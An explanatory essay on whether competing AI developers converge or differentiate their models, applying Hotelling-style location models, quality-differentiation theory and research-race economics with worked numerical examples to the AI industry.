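# Whether AI developers differentiate or converge when racing for capability

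## What it means for AI developers to differentiate or converge

AI developers are firms that train artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They compete to reach the frontier, the best performance of any model available at a given date. They can differentiate, so that each firm's model excels at something different, or converge on similar products. Economists have studied this choice in other industries since the 1920s. Whether AI developers differentiate or converge depends a good deal on what one compares, because two models can be equal in overall quality and still be good at different things.

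Buyers have the most direct interest in the outcome. If models are interchangeable, a company can take the cheapest one and switch whenever a rival cuts its price. Matt Rogers, co-founder of the company Mill, made roughly this case in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), saying that some open-source language models are "as good without the price tag". But when interchangeable models all do badly at the same task, the buyer has no better one to switch to. This condition is usually called monoculture, which here means that developers' models have the same or nearly the same strengths and weaknesses.

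The word "monoculture" comes from a slightly different worry. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied what happens when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each of them and still leave society worse off, because the decision-makers all make the same mistakes. If every employer uses the same software, an applicant it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the claim that monoculture is more likely than variety to shut the same people out of a whole domain.

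Another reason investors worry about convergence is that it is hard to make money on interchangeable goods. When buyers see no difference between two sellers, either seller can take the other's customers by charging a little less. The undercutting stops only near marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. For an AI model, that unit is another answer, and a price that just covers the computing time for that answer leaves nothing to repay the cost of training. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, described the fear in terms of a commodity "as interchangeable as salt or wheat".

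Some people worry about the race itself, which may intensify with crowding, as more developers come close to the frontier. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. Rivals who learn that they are close in capability cut safety drastically in order to win, while rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. The number of racers may also matter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) argues that splitting an industry among more firms moves its resources from safety to speed. But a developer that trails badly might also cut safety to catch up, so a spread-out field is not obviously safe.

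### How a developer makes and sells a model

A developer turns computing power, data and research into a model. In pre-training, the model first learns to predict text from a very large and often public collection. Further training then shapes it with example answers, human judgements of its output and tasks whose results a computer can check. Research determines which methods the developer uses at each stage and how capable a model it can train with a given amount of computing power. Once the model is on sale, its users supply more data. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point to users' prompts and corrections, which can be used for later fine-tuning and can give an early entrant a growing advantage.

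Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, represent AI development with a production function, a rule that maps a developer's investments to its capabilities in areas such as coding and mathematics. Two developers with equal budgets can then end up with different models if, for example, one has better code to train on or a research team that knows more about mathematics.

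Developers sell access mainly through subscriptions, which have a fixed monthly fee, and by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. Businesses that build a model into their own software usually pay by the token. A token can be a single character or a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives an English average of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, so a million tokens, the usual unit for quoting prices, is around 750,000 words. Models that reason before they reply also produce tokens that users don't see in the answer, and OpenAI counts these as output. When developers bill by the token, their revenue depends on how much work customers give the models. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst describes customers deploying more AI agents, each taking more steps and using more tokens per task. Some developers also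 release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### Five things that can converge

People who say that AI models are "all becoming the same" may have any of five things in mind.

Capability level is how good a model is overall, which a single headline score is meant to measure. Crowding means that developers' models converge in capability level.

A model's capability profile is its pattern of relative strengths and weaknesses across tasks, regardless of its overall level. A weak model and a strong one have the same profile if both are better at mathematics than at writing by the same proportion. Monoculture is the convergence of models' profiles. Raman and colleagues stress the distinction between profile and overall level because equally competitive models give users a real choice only if their profiles differ.

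A research line is a technical approach or problem that a firm can spend its research effort on. Two developers may both pursue reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, or one of them may pursue a different architecture. Firms on the same research line can still have different profiles, because training on different data can give their models different strengths. It is also possible to arrive at much the same product through different research lines.

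Behaviour and outputs are what a model does when someone uses it, including its answers, mistakes and tone, the requests it refuses and how safely it acts. Similar scores are weak evidence that two models behave alike. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 mathematics questions correctly. If they miss the same 20 questions, the second model can't correct any of the first's mistakes. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about 4 questions. The capability profiles are identical in the two cases, so telling them apart requires comparing individual answers. Similar scores also don't show whether models share safety flaws. Choi and colleagues warn that nearly all AI systems may inherit the same biases from a few underlying models.

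Market position is who buys a developer's models, for what purpose and on what terms. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead at the time largely to its early focus on enterprise customers. A position can outlast the technical difference that created it. If a company's staff have built their routines around one assistant, and the assistant has learned their preferences, switching to an equally good rival would disrupt their work.

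### Level and profile in a two-skill example

An invented case with two developers and two skills makes the separation between level and profile concrete. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Situation | Developer A (coding / writing) | Developer B (coding / writing) | Average score of each | Best available (coding / writing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 50 | 60 / 60 |
| Higher level, distinct profiles | 90 / 70 | 70 / 90 | 80 | 90 / 90 |
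| Higher level, monoculture | 80 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 80 | 80 / 80 |

Each developer's average rises from 50 to 80 in both later situations, so a ranking by average score would be the same in both. But someone who uses both models gets 90 for coding and 90 for writing when the profiles are distinct, and only 80 for each under monoculture, where the second model adds nothing.

The two developers tie on average in every row, so the table shows levels rising without any crowding. Crowding would occur if, for example, A stayed at 90/70 while B climbed from 40/60 to 70/90. The gap in averages would close from 30 points to zero, but A would still be the better coder and B would now be the better writer. Conversely, developers at 90/90 and 45/45 are far apart in level but have the same profile. If the gap on every skill closes, however, the profiles can't stay distinct.

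How distinct the profiles remain also depends on how the difference is measured. In points, the gaps are the same in both rows, with A leading by 20 in coding and B leading by 20 in writing. Raman and colleagues use a proportional measure in their theory. They treat each developer's scores as an arrow with one axis per skill and take the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine rises from 0.92 in the first row to 0.97 in the second, a step towards monoculture, because 20 points is a smaller share of a larger score.

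Real Arena ratings add a further difficulty because they have no natural zero. They are computed from users' blind choices between two models' answers on the LM Arena site. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave each model's chance of winning unchanged, but it would push the cosine for the first row above 0.999. Raman and colleagues therefore subtract each developer's overall strength and each category's general difficulty, and compare the remainders. In the invented example, the remainders are 10 points up or down in both of the first two rows, so the profiles count as equally distinct.

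### Vertical and horizontal differentiation

Economists sort product differences by looking at which products buyers choose when the prices are the same, a test set out in the textbook chapter *Vertical product differentiation* (1991).

Differentiation is vertical when all buyers agree on which product is better, as with a developer's flagship model and its cheaper alternative. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sells GPT-6 Luna as a lower-priced offshoot of GPT-6 Astra. At equal prices and speeds, few buyers would have reason to choose Luna. Both models sell because some buyers will pay more than others for extra quality.

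Differentiation is horizontal when different buyers choose different products at the same price. If the 90/70 and 70/90 models from the table sold at the same price, a software company would choose the model that codes better and a publisher would choose the one that writes better. *Horizontal Product Differentiation* (Elizalde, 2021) explains that sellers value this because a firm that raises its price loses only some of its customers. The firm therefore has some market power and need not match every price cut by a rival.

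Level corresponds only loosely to vertical differentiation, and profile to horizontal differentiation. A profile describes only the model, whereas horizontal differentiation also depends on what buyers want. If every buyer wanted a model only for coding, they would all choose the 90/70 model, and the difference in profile would amount to a difference in quality. Models with identical profiles can also appeal to different people because of their tone or what they refuse to do.

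### Kinds of evidence

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions about costs, buyers and rivals. Most look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can do better by changing only its own. In such an equilibrium, developers may all prefer a slower race and still run at full speed, because none of them gains by slowing down alone. A formal model can explain how competition might lead developers to differentiate or converge, but the result is only as reliable as the assumptions about how developers behave.

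Experiments put people in a simplified contest and record their choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, examines how players choose between safe and unsafe development as their position in a race changes. Researchers can vary one condition at a time in an experiment, which no one can do with the real industry. But experiments are less realistic, because participants in a short game don't run a laboratory or answer to investors. Earlier technology races are real cases with known outcomes, though each had its own costs, patents and customers, and some of those conditions may be missing in AI.

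Leaderboards and benchmarks, which rank models by users' votes or by scores on fixed tests, give the most direct evidence of capability level and profile. They cover only the skills that someone chose to test, and a measured difference may mean little in daily use. They also reveal little about causes. Raman and colleagues say their data do not establish that evaluation causes convergence, since competition and model development evolve together. Comparing models' individual answers can detect shared mistakes that equal scores don't show, though the result depends on which questions the researchers ask.

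Usage and price data show how buyers spend their money, which is the best available test of whether they treat models as substitutes. However, much of the public data comes from intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many developers' models. OpenRouter handles a fraction of all use, and software chooses the model for some of its traffic, so a shift in the figures need not reflect a person's preference. Case reports, drawn from company announcements, journalism and legal filings, are often the only evidence of developers' research lines and of why a developer chose its customers or its safety policy. They are also the easiest evidence to pick selectively, and a firm has commercial reasons to describe its own strategy as distinctive.

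## Theory of product choice: why sellers cluster or spread out

In 1838 the French economist Antoine Cournot imagined two owners of mineral springs who sell identical water and pay nothing to produce it, and concluded that both would earn a profit. Joseph Bertrand, a mathematician, rejected this in 1883. *Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) retells his objection that a slight price cut would nearly double either owner's profit, so the two would keep undercutting each other until the price reached marginal cost, which is zero for the springs. AI investors worry about the same kind of undercutting.

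Bertrand's argument assumes that products are identical, that buyers notice and act on small price differences, and that each seller can serve the whole market. AI developers may well lack that capacity. A developer that is short of computing power can't take on all of a rival's customers, so it gains less from undercutting, and prices can stay above marginal cost. The argument also doesn't apply if buyers don't see AI models as the commodity that some investors fear.

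### Two sellers on a street

Harold Hotelling, an American economist, pointed out that a real shop doesn't lose all its customers when it raises its price a little. Some stay because they live nearer to it, like the way the owner does business, or are related to him. Hotelling pictured buyers spaced evenly along a street with two shops on it. Each buyer buys one unit from the shop where the price plus the cost of the trip is lower.

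Hotelling's street can also represent a range of product characteristics. He applied it to cider, which ranges from sweet to sour, with each buyer positioned at the sourness he likes best. A street for AI models could run from pure coding to pure writing, with each buyer positioned according to their mix of work. A developer with a fixed training budget has to choose a position, because whatever it spends on coding it can't spend on writing. That position is its model's capability profile, and a buyer's travel cost represents what they lose by using a model suited to someone else's work.

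Textbooks often begin by assuming fixed prices, though Hotelling himself didn't. Suppose the street runs from 0 to 1, with shop A at 0.3 and shop B at 0.8. Buyers go to the nearer shop, so the boundary between them is at 0.55 and A serves 55 per cent of the street. If B moves to 0.31, it serves almost 70 per cent. A can then win most of the street back by moving to 0.32. The shops stop moving only when both are at 0.5, where each serves half the street. They would also serve half each at 0.25 and 0.75, and the average trip would be half as long, but either shop could then gain by moving slightly towards the middle.

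The shops reliably end up at the same point only when there are two of them. Three shops never settle, because the outer two move inward and take the middle one's customers until it moves past one of them. Four settle in two pairs, at 0.25 and 0.75. Several companies train leading AI models, so even the fixed-price version of the theory gives no strong reason to expect them all to converge on one point, and a few clusters would be just as consistent with it.

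Hotelling let prices vary and reached much the same conclusion as the two-shop story. He calculated that a shop moving towards its rival would gain more from the larger stretch of street behind it than it lost to sharper competition. It should stop just short of copying the rival, since an exact copy would start Bertrand's price war. He thought this helped to explain an "excessive sameness" in furniture, cars, clothing and even churches.

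### Why price competition drives sellers apart

Hotelling's profit formula draws the shops together, but *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that it stops applying before they meet. Hotelling had assumed that the cost of a trip is proportional to its length. For every buyer who lives beyond shop B, the trip to shop A then costs more than the trip to B by the same amount, which is the cost of travelling between the shops. Once A's discount exceeds that amount, A wins all of those buyers. When the shops are close together, a small discount is enough, so the undercutting never settles and no pair of prices is stable. For shops placed symmetrically, stable prices exist only if each is within a quarter of the street's length from its own end. *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition* (Pitchik and Osborne, 1987) credits William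 Vickrey with spotting the same problem in 1964.

d'Aspremont and colleagues then changed one assumption so that stable prices would exist everywhere. They let the cost of a trip rise with the square of its length. Call the cost of travelling the whole street t. Half the street then costs only a quarter of t.

Put A at 0 charging p, and B at 1 charging q. A buyer at point x is indifferent between them when

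p + t·x² = q + t·(1 − x)²

which gives x = 1/2 + (q − p)/(2t). Everyone to the left of x buys from A, so with no production costs A's profit is p times x. That profit is largest when p = (t + q)/2. B faces the same problem in mirror image and chooses q = (t + p)/2. The two conditions hold together only when both prices equal t, and each shop then earns t/2. If both stand at the same spot, Bertrand's argument applies and each earns nothing.

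The last step is to check that neither shop would leave its end of the street. The table shows prices and profits, in units of t, as A moves a quarter of the way in, with two symmetrical arrangements for comparison.

| Positions | A's price | B's price | A's share | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite ends | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A moves in to 0.25, prices unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 62.5% | 0.63 | 0.38 |
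| A moves in to 0.25, prices adjust | 0.81 | 0.69 | 54% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Both a quarter in | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both at the centre | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If prices stayed fixed, the move would win A another eighth of the street and raise its profit from 0.50 to 0.63. The fixed-price model includes only this effect of winning customers. But when prices can change, B cuts its price by nearly a third, A has to lower its own, and A's profit ends up at 0.44, less than it earned at the end of the street. A loses more from stronger price competition than it gains from the extra customers. The same is true of a step inwards of any size, so the shops stay at opposite ends.

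The result depends partly on cost rising with the square of distance. d'Aspremont and colleagues also found a cost that rises ever more steeply with distance but still leaves some positions without stable prices. However, *Product differences and prices* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse) later showed that, under assumptions like Hotelling's, shops never drift together when stable prices exist everywhere.

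The reversal depends on the assumption that sellers choose positions first and prices afterwards, knowing that a rival will reprice in response. AI developers plausibly fit this assumption, because a developer can change its prices in a day, while giving a model different strengths takes new data and more training. It is harder to judge whether buyers' losses rise steeply as a model suits them less well. Buyers can often make up for a slightly unsuitable model by writing better instructions, while a badly unsuitable one may be useless to them. That would fit losses that start small and climb steeply, but it is a guess about buyers.

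Each buyer on Hotelling's street also uses only one shop, whereas a company can use one AI model for coding and another for customer letters. Anderson and Foros study a version of the street in which buyers may take both products. A seller can charge such a buyer only for what its product adds to the one the buyer already has. When the products overlap, the price rises and then falls as they improve. If they become good enough, each seller may earn the most by pricing so high that buyers take only one. An AI model with the same profile as its rival adds almost nothing for a buyer who uses both, so developers have another reason to differ when buyers combine models.

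### What brings sellers back together

Without price competition, nothing offsets the incentive to move closer to rivals to win customers. Before deregulation, for example, airlines in the United States couldn't set their own fares, so they could fly at the same hours as their rivals without risking a price war. Elections have no prices, and Hotelling used them as an example of clustering. He thought each party makes its platform resemble the other's because its committed supporters have no better alternative and the voters in between could choose either party.

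Parts of the AI market lack price competition. The developer of a free chatbot can't cut its price to compete with a similar rival, so it may as well aim for the largest group of users. Votes on the LM Arena site don't involve prices either, so a developer that trains for them has Hotelling's incentive to move toward the middle. The argument for spreading out is stronger when developers sell to businesses that pay by the token, because a cheaper rival can win those customers over.

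Sellers can also choose the same location without a price war if buyers' tastes vary enough in ways the sellers can't observe. *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity* (de Palma, Thisse and colleagues, 1985) proved that, under this condition, any number of firms will gather at the centre and still charge more than marginal cost.

Suppose two shops, A and B, share an address, and each buyer privately prefers one of them by an amount worth between zero and m, with these preferences spread evenly in both directions. If A undercuts B slightly, only the buyers who were nearly indifferent switch. A's share of the market is 1/2 + (q − p)/(2m), which is the earlier formula with m in place of t. Both shops therefore charge m and earn m/2, even though they are in the same place. Because buyers' preferences already protect prices, a shop that moves away from the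 centre mostly loses customers.

For AI models, m would include a liking for one assistant's tone, trust in the company behind it and the trouble of switching to another. These can be large for a person who has used the same assistant every day for a year. They are probably smaller for an engineer who compares several models on their employer's tasks and can switch by editing a line of code. De Palma and colleagues' condition is therefore more plausible for consumer chatbots than for models that businesses build into software. If it holds, developers could have the same capability profile and still make money.

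### Choosing how good to be

Differentiation on Hotelling's street is horizontal, but price competition also gives sellers a reason to differ vertically, in quality. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, showed this for two firms that first choose quality and then set prices, with buyers who differ in income. The textbook version simplifies the arithmetic by having buyers differ in their taste for quality instead.

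Suppose buyers' tastes for quality are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 1.25. A buyer with taste 0.25 will pay $0.25 for each extra point of quality, and a buyer with taste 1.25 will pay $1.25. Production costs nothing, and everyone buys one product or the other. Let g be the quality gap between the firms, P the better firm's price and p the weaker firm's price.

A buyer with taste (P − p)/g is indifferent, because the extra quality is worth exactly the extra price. Buyers with higher tastes choose the better product. The better firm's profit is therefore P × [1.25 − (P − p)/g], and the weaker firm's is p × [(P − p)/g − 0.25]. Maximising each gives P = (1.25g + p)/2 and p = (P − 0.25g)/2, so P = 0.75g and p = 0.25g. The dividing taste is then 0.5, so the better firm serves three quarters of the market and earns 0.5625g, while the weaker firm serves a quarter and earns 0.0625g.

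Both firms' profits grow in proportion to the quality gap between them, so both earn less if the weaker firm catches up. If the best achievable quality is 100 and one firm reaches it, the other does best at 50, where it earns about 3 and its rival earns about 28. It would earn less at 60 because the gap would be narrower. Below 50, the buyers who care least about quality would drop out unless the weaker firm cut its price further.

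Because of that nine-to-one split, each firm would rather be the better one. Shaked and Sutton explain that the better firm always earns more because it could charge the same price as its rival and take every customer. Their model doesn't determine which firm that will be. The theory therefore favours a gap in capability, but it also implies that each firm has a strong incentive to be the one ahead.

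The outcome is very different with three firms. Shaked and Sutton show that when the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest, at most two products can make sales at a positive price. Competition between the two best pushes their prices so low that nobody would take a worse product even for free. No firm will accept third place, so if three or more have entered, competition in quality drives them to the top level and all of them earn zero. Firms that foresee this stay out, and exactly two enter. (The range from 0.25 to 1.25 in the textbook case is too wide for this limit to apply, since the keenest buyer cares five times as much about quality as the least keen.)

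These results assume that any firm can pick any quality up to the maximum at no extra cost, which is clearly not true of AI developers. A better model generally takes more research and computing power, so a developer in second place may have failed to catch up rather than chosen to stay behind for profit. The frontier also keeps moving, so no developer can settle at a permanent maximum. In Shaked and Sutton's theory, each firm sells one product, but an AI developer can sell a flagship model and a cheaper one. A leader that does so takes the lower-quality position that its rival would occupy in the theory. The point about prices carries over more safely. A developer that matches the leader's quality can win the leader's customers more easily, but it earns less from each of them.

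### Products with several attributes

Hotelling's model places sellers along a street, which has only one dimension, but real products differ in many ways. *Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces* (Irmen and Thisse, 1996) models two firms that compete on any number of attributes. When one attribute matters enough to buyers, the firms go to opposite ends of it and match each other on all the rest. The paper is subtitled "Hotelling was Almost Right" because his prediction that firms would match each other fails on only one attribute.

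Ansari, Economides and Steckel (1996), in *The Max-Min-Min Principle of Product Differentiation*, found the same pattern with two and three attributes. In their two-attribute model, firms choose positions on a square instead of a street, and travel costs are quadratic in both directions. If one attribute counts for more than 2.46 times as much as the other, the firms settle at opposite ends of the important attribute and in the middle of the minor one. If the attributes are closer in importance, either can separate the firms, though both firms earn more when they differ on the one buyers care about more.

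Opposite corners of the square, where the firms would differ on both attributes, are not stable. A firm in a corner can win customers by moving inwards along one attribute while the other still separates it from its rival. The two forces that conflict on a single street can therefore both prevail, each on a different attribute. Irmen and Thisse note that prices also need not fall when products become more alike, as long as the products still differ on the attribute that matters most. Ansari and colleagues give the example of ice cream, where fat ranged from none to about 22 grams a serving across brands, while carbohydrates hardly varied from about 25 grams.

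In an AI version, developers would match each other on most skills and differ on one attribute, such as whether the model is built for programmers or for conversation. The result depends on the assumption that buyers agree about which attribute matters most but prefer different points along it. AI buyers fit this only in part, since a hospital may care most about privacy and a software firm about long coding tasks. Accuracy isn't such an attribute, because everybody wants more of it. Tone, caution and level of detail are better candidates, because people's preferences for them differ.

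The pattern can also mislead anyone who measures convergence. Ansari and colleagues warn that products will seem alike if researchers fail to observe the one attribute on which firms differ. AI models could converge on every benchmark in a set covering mathematics, science and general knowledge while their developers still differ widely on something that none of the benchmarks measures.

### Spending on one technology or several

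These firms choose products, but not how much to spend on research or which technology to pursue. The economist John Sutton took up those questions in books published in 1991 and 1998. *The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008) explains his theory in some detail.

A larger market ordinarily supports more firms. Suppose each firm pays a fixed sum to enter a market and all firms sell the same good. In Sheldon's example, the number of firms is the square root of the ratio of market size to entry cost. A market worth 100 with an entry cost of 1 supports ten firms, and a market worth 400 supports twenty. But if firms can raise quality by spending on research, a larger market makes it worth spending more. In what Sutton calls escalation, the cost of staying in the race grows with the market, and the number of firms may stop rising.

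Whether escalation drives everyone onto one technology depends on what a big spender can gain. Sutton measures this with a parameter called alpha, which is high when a firm that outspends its rivals can win a large share of the industry's sales. For that to happen, research has to improve products enough for buyers to pay more, and progress on one research line has to attract customers away from the others, either because buyers see the products as substitutes or because the same research improves several kinds of product. When both conditions hold, the industry concentrates around a few big spenders, and low spenders on rival technologies can disappear. When research is effective but the research lines serve separate needs, the industry stays split among many firms even if they spend heavily.

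*Technology and Market Structure*, Vahaly's review of Sutton's 1998 book, gives colour film as Sutton's example of a high-alpha industry. *Technological concentrations*, a 2000 review of the book in Times Higher Education, reports that pharmaceuticals count as low-alpha despite their large research budgets. That makes sense, because a better heart drug doesn't take customers from an antibiotic.

The main difficulty is that nobody can measure alpha directly. Sutton infers it from the ratio of research spending to sales and from the largest product class's share of industry sales. Among industries that spend heavily on research, concentration should rise with that share. Marin and Siotis, in *Innovation and Market Structure*, tested the theory on narrowly defined markets in the chemical industry and found strong support. But the result depends on where one draws the market boundaries, and Times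 Higher Education's reviewers doubted that they could be drawn cleanly. Industrial flowmeters, for example, may use any of nine technologies, and a maker of ultrasonic meters may worry more about other ultrasonics firms than about other meter makers.

General-purpose AI models seem to meet the conditions for escalation fairly well. One large training run improves coding, translation and customer support together, so a developer that outspends its rivals can take market share in all three, including from firms with specialised models. That would leave room for only a few developers and push them towards a common research line, though not necessarily towards the same capability profile. Fields where a better chatbot can't substitute for a specialised model, such as robot control or protein design, could support separate research lines with their own leading firms.

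*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) explains that Sutton's theory gives a minimum level of concentration by assuming free entry, entry costs that a firm can't recover, and no losses for any firm that enters. Gilbert adds that the minimum may be quite low, so the theory often allows a wide range of outcomes. The no-loss assumption is the doubtful one for AI, because investors who hope for a large prize later can fund a loss-making developer for years. In the meantime, more developers can compete at the frontier than the market's revenue would support.

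## Theory of research races: when rivals pursue the same line of research

A firm that picks a research line may spend years on it and find nothing, or find the answer a month after a rival, whereas a shop in Hotelling's model has something to sell wherever it locates. This uncertainty changes firms' incentives. A crowded line is less of a threat if most of the firms on it will probably fail. And if the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, a firm will care more about its own chance of winning than about whether anyone finds the answer.

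Most economic models of research races focus on how much firms spend and how fast they work. In the standard version, firms keep entering a single race until the expected winnings only just cover the cost. Recent models of AI have a similar focus. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each laboratory chooses what share of its effort to put into research, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines how long rivals keep advancing a technology before they stop. Neither choice determines the direction of research, since two developers could both double their budgets and still work on the same thing. To study direction separately, economists often hold the amount of research fixed and let firms choose only which lines of research to pursue.

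### Two problems and a shared prize

Suppose two firms each have one research team, and there are two open problems. A team is sure to solve whichever problem it works on. One solution is worth 100 and the other 40. If both firms work on the same problem, each is equally likely to finish first, so each can expect half the solution's value.

Both firms choose the problem worth 100, because sharing it brings each of them 50 and a firm that left for the other problem would get only 40. Together they produce 100, but they would produce 140 if each took a different problem. A firm that switched would lose 10, while its rival would gain 50 from having the larger problem to itself. The private return to variety is therefore −10 and the social return is +40. The difference is the rival's gain, which the firm has no reason to count.

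Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) begin *On the Direction of Innovation* with a more general version of this example, in which success is uncertain. One researcher solves a problem with probability p, and two researchers solve it with probability q, which is less than 2p because they partly duplicate each other's work. A second researcher on the better problem adds (q − p) times the problem's value to society's expected gain, but personally expects q/2 times that value. In the example above, p and q are both 1, so the second team adds nothing but still expects 50.

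Hopenhayn and Squintani's full model spreads many researchers over many problems. Researchers keep joining a problem until its average return per researcher is no higher than elsewhere, but it would be better for society if they chose based on how much one more researcher adds. Under the usual assumptions about research races, too many researchers end up on the problems with the highest returns and too few on the rest. The overcrowded problems need not be the most important ones, since an easy problem with a modest prize can become just as overcrowded. In a rough calculation, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the best allocation would produce up to about 20 per cent more value than the competitive one.

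They think that the losses over time can be much larger. A good problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year, so society can leave some good problems for later, but a researcher who waits will probably find that someone else has solved the problem. Each success also forces the losing researchers to spend resources moving to a new problem. Patents don't correct this, because they reward whoever solves a problem and nobody can claim one before solving it.

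Adding firms can reduce the neglect of the smaller problem. If a third firm joined the two in the example and all three worked on the larger problem, each would expect 33. One would then switch to the problem worth 40, and together the firms would produce the full 140. Hopenhayn and Squintani rule out this remedy by fixing the total number of researchers, so their result covers how researchers are divided among problems but not whether there are too many or too few of them.

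### Different approaches to one problem

Rivals can also share a goal and differ in method. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two research teams that each choose a project from a range. Projects that are closer together are more likely to succeed or fail together. Projects far from the middle are more unusual and cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it collects its full value.

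A hypothetical race between firms A and B for a single prize of 100 illustrates the problem. The standard approach works with probability 0.5, either for every firm that uses it or for none. An unusual approach works with probability 0.3, independently of the standard one. If both firms succeed, each has an even chance of winning the prize.

| Approaches | A's expected prize | B's expected prize | Total |
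|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the standard approach | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| B switches to the unusual approach | 42.5 | 22.5 | 65 |

B stays with the standard approach because switching would lower its payoff by 2.5, even though society would gain 15. Dasgupta and Maskin explain that when a firm moves away from its rival's approach, the rival becomes more likely to succeed if the firm fails. This benefits society, but the firm earns nothing from it, so competing firms choose projects that are too similar.

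If the unusual approach were as promising as the standard one, B would switch without any encouragement, since its expected prize would rise from 25 to 37.5. This helps reconcile Dasgupta and Maskin with Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986), which found that neither firms nor society care about similarity for its own sake. The bias towards similar projects appears when choosing a different one puts a firm at a disadvantage. It probably does in AI, where a developer that abandons the standard architecture also gives up the software, published results and experience built around it.

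Dasgupta and Maskin also conclude that firms in winner-take-all races spend too much to improve their chances and, under some conditions, take too much risk. A firm that loses narrowly earns no more than one that loses badly, so firms have little to lose by taking risks. Klette and de Meza (1986) similarly found that, when invention times are distributed symmetrically, competition can't make research safer than is best for society and may make it riskier. These results don't show whether firms spend too much overall, because the unusual projects they neglect are also the expensive ones.

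### When both firms can sell what they discover

In the examples so far, only one firm collects the prize. Suppose instead that two firms can both sell the same discovery. One line of research leads to a product worth 100 to a sole seller, and another leads to a product worth 60. The two products don't compete with each other. Each firm succeeds with probability p, independently of its rival. If both succeed on the same line, they undercut each other's prices until neither makes a profit, as in Bertrand's model.

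Suppose the rival is already on the line worth 100, and each firm independently succeeds with probability p. A firm that joins the rival earns something only if it succeeds and the rival fails, so it expects p × (1 − p) × 100. On the other line it would expect p × 60. Joining the rival is the better choice when (1 − p) × 100 is more than 60, or when p is below 0.4.

| Chance of success | Expected profit from joining the rival | Expected profit on the other line |
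|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 48 |

If the rival has a 0.2 chance of success, the firm can aim for the more valuable product without much fear of a price war. At 0.8, the firm would probably face a price war over that product, so the smaller market is worth more to it.

Gerlach, Roende and Stahl (2002), in *Market and Technical Risk in R&D*, found the same effect in Hotelling's model, where firms choose positions along a street. In their version, firms then learn whether their research has succeeded and set prices. If success is certain, they locate at opposite ends, as d'Aspremont and colleagues showed. But if a rival may fail, a firm also considers what it would earn alone. A lone seller earns most in the middle, because its most distant buyer is closer there and will pay a higher price.

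Suppose both firms are in the middle and one considers a small step outwards of length s. With t again as the cost of travelling the whole street, the step lowers the firm's profit by about t × s if only that firm succeeds, and raises it by about half that if both succeed. The firm therefore stays in the middle as long as its rival is at least half as likely to fail as to succeed, which holds up to a success probability of two thirds. Above that, the firms move apart, and they reach opposite ends at a probability of about 0.92.

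Anything that makes a firm more likely to end up alone strengthens clustering, and patents have this effect. Leaks have the opposite effect. If a failed firm can learn enough from a successful one to enter the market, both are more likely to face competition, so they choose positions further apart. Gerlach and colleagues mention employees who change jobs or talk informally as sources of such leaks. AI developers hire from one another, so this part of the theory gives them a reason to aim at different products. (If a rival can simply copy the distinctive product once it exists, being different may no longer pay.)

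Gerlach and colleagues also let firms choose between a safe method that yields an ordinary product and a risky one that may yield a better product. In some cases both firms aim for the middle of the street, but one uses the safe method and the other uses the risky one.

### Backing several approaches at once

A large firm can pursue more than one approach. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) models firms that each choose a set of approaches to the same innovation. Every approach is equally likely to be the one that works, but some cost more to try. There are no patents, so every firm that tried the successful approach gets the innovation and then competes with the others that have it.

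Suppose two firms are choosing which approaches to back, and each approach has a 10 per cent chance of being the right one. A firm earns 20 if nobody innovates, 100 if it innovates alone, 30 if both innovate and nothing if only its rival does. Backing an approach that the rival has ignored is worth 10 per cent of the difference between 100 and 20, which is 8. Backing one that the rival has also chosen is worth 10 per cent of 30, which is 3. Both firms will therefore back every approach that costs less than 3. Only one will back those that cost between 3 and 8, and neither will back those that cost more than 8.

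If price competition becomes fiercer, a firm might earn, say, 10 instead of 20 if nobody innovates and 20 instead of 30 if both do. Being the only backer of an approach is now worth 9, and being the second is worth 2. Some expensive approaches gain their first backer, while some cheap ones lose their second. Letina proves more generally that fiercer competition increases variety and reduces duplication. Total research spending can rise or fall, depending on which change is larger, so spending figures alone can't show whether firms are converging.

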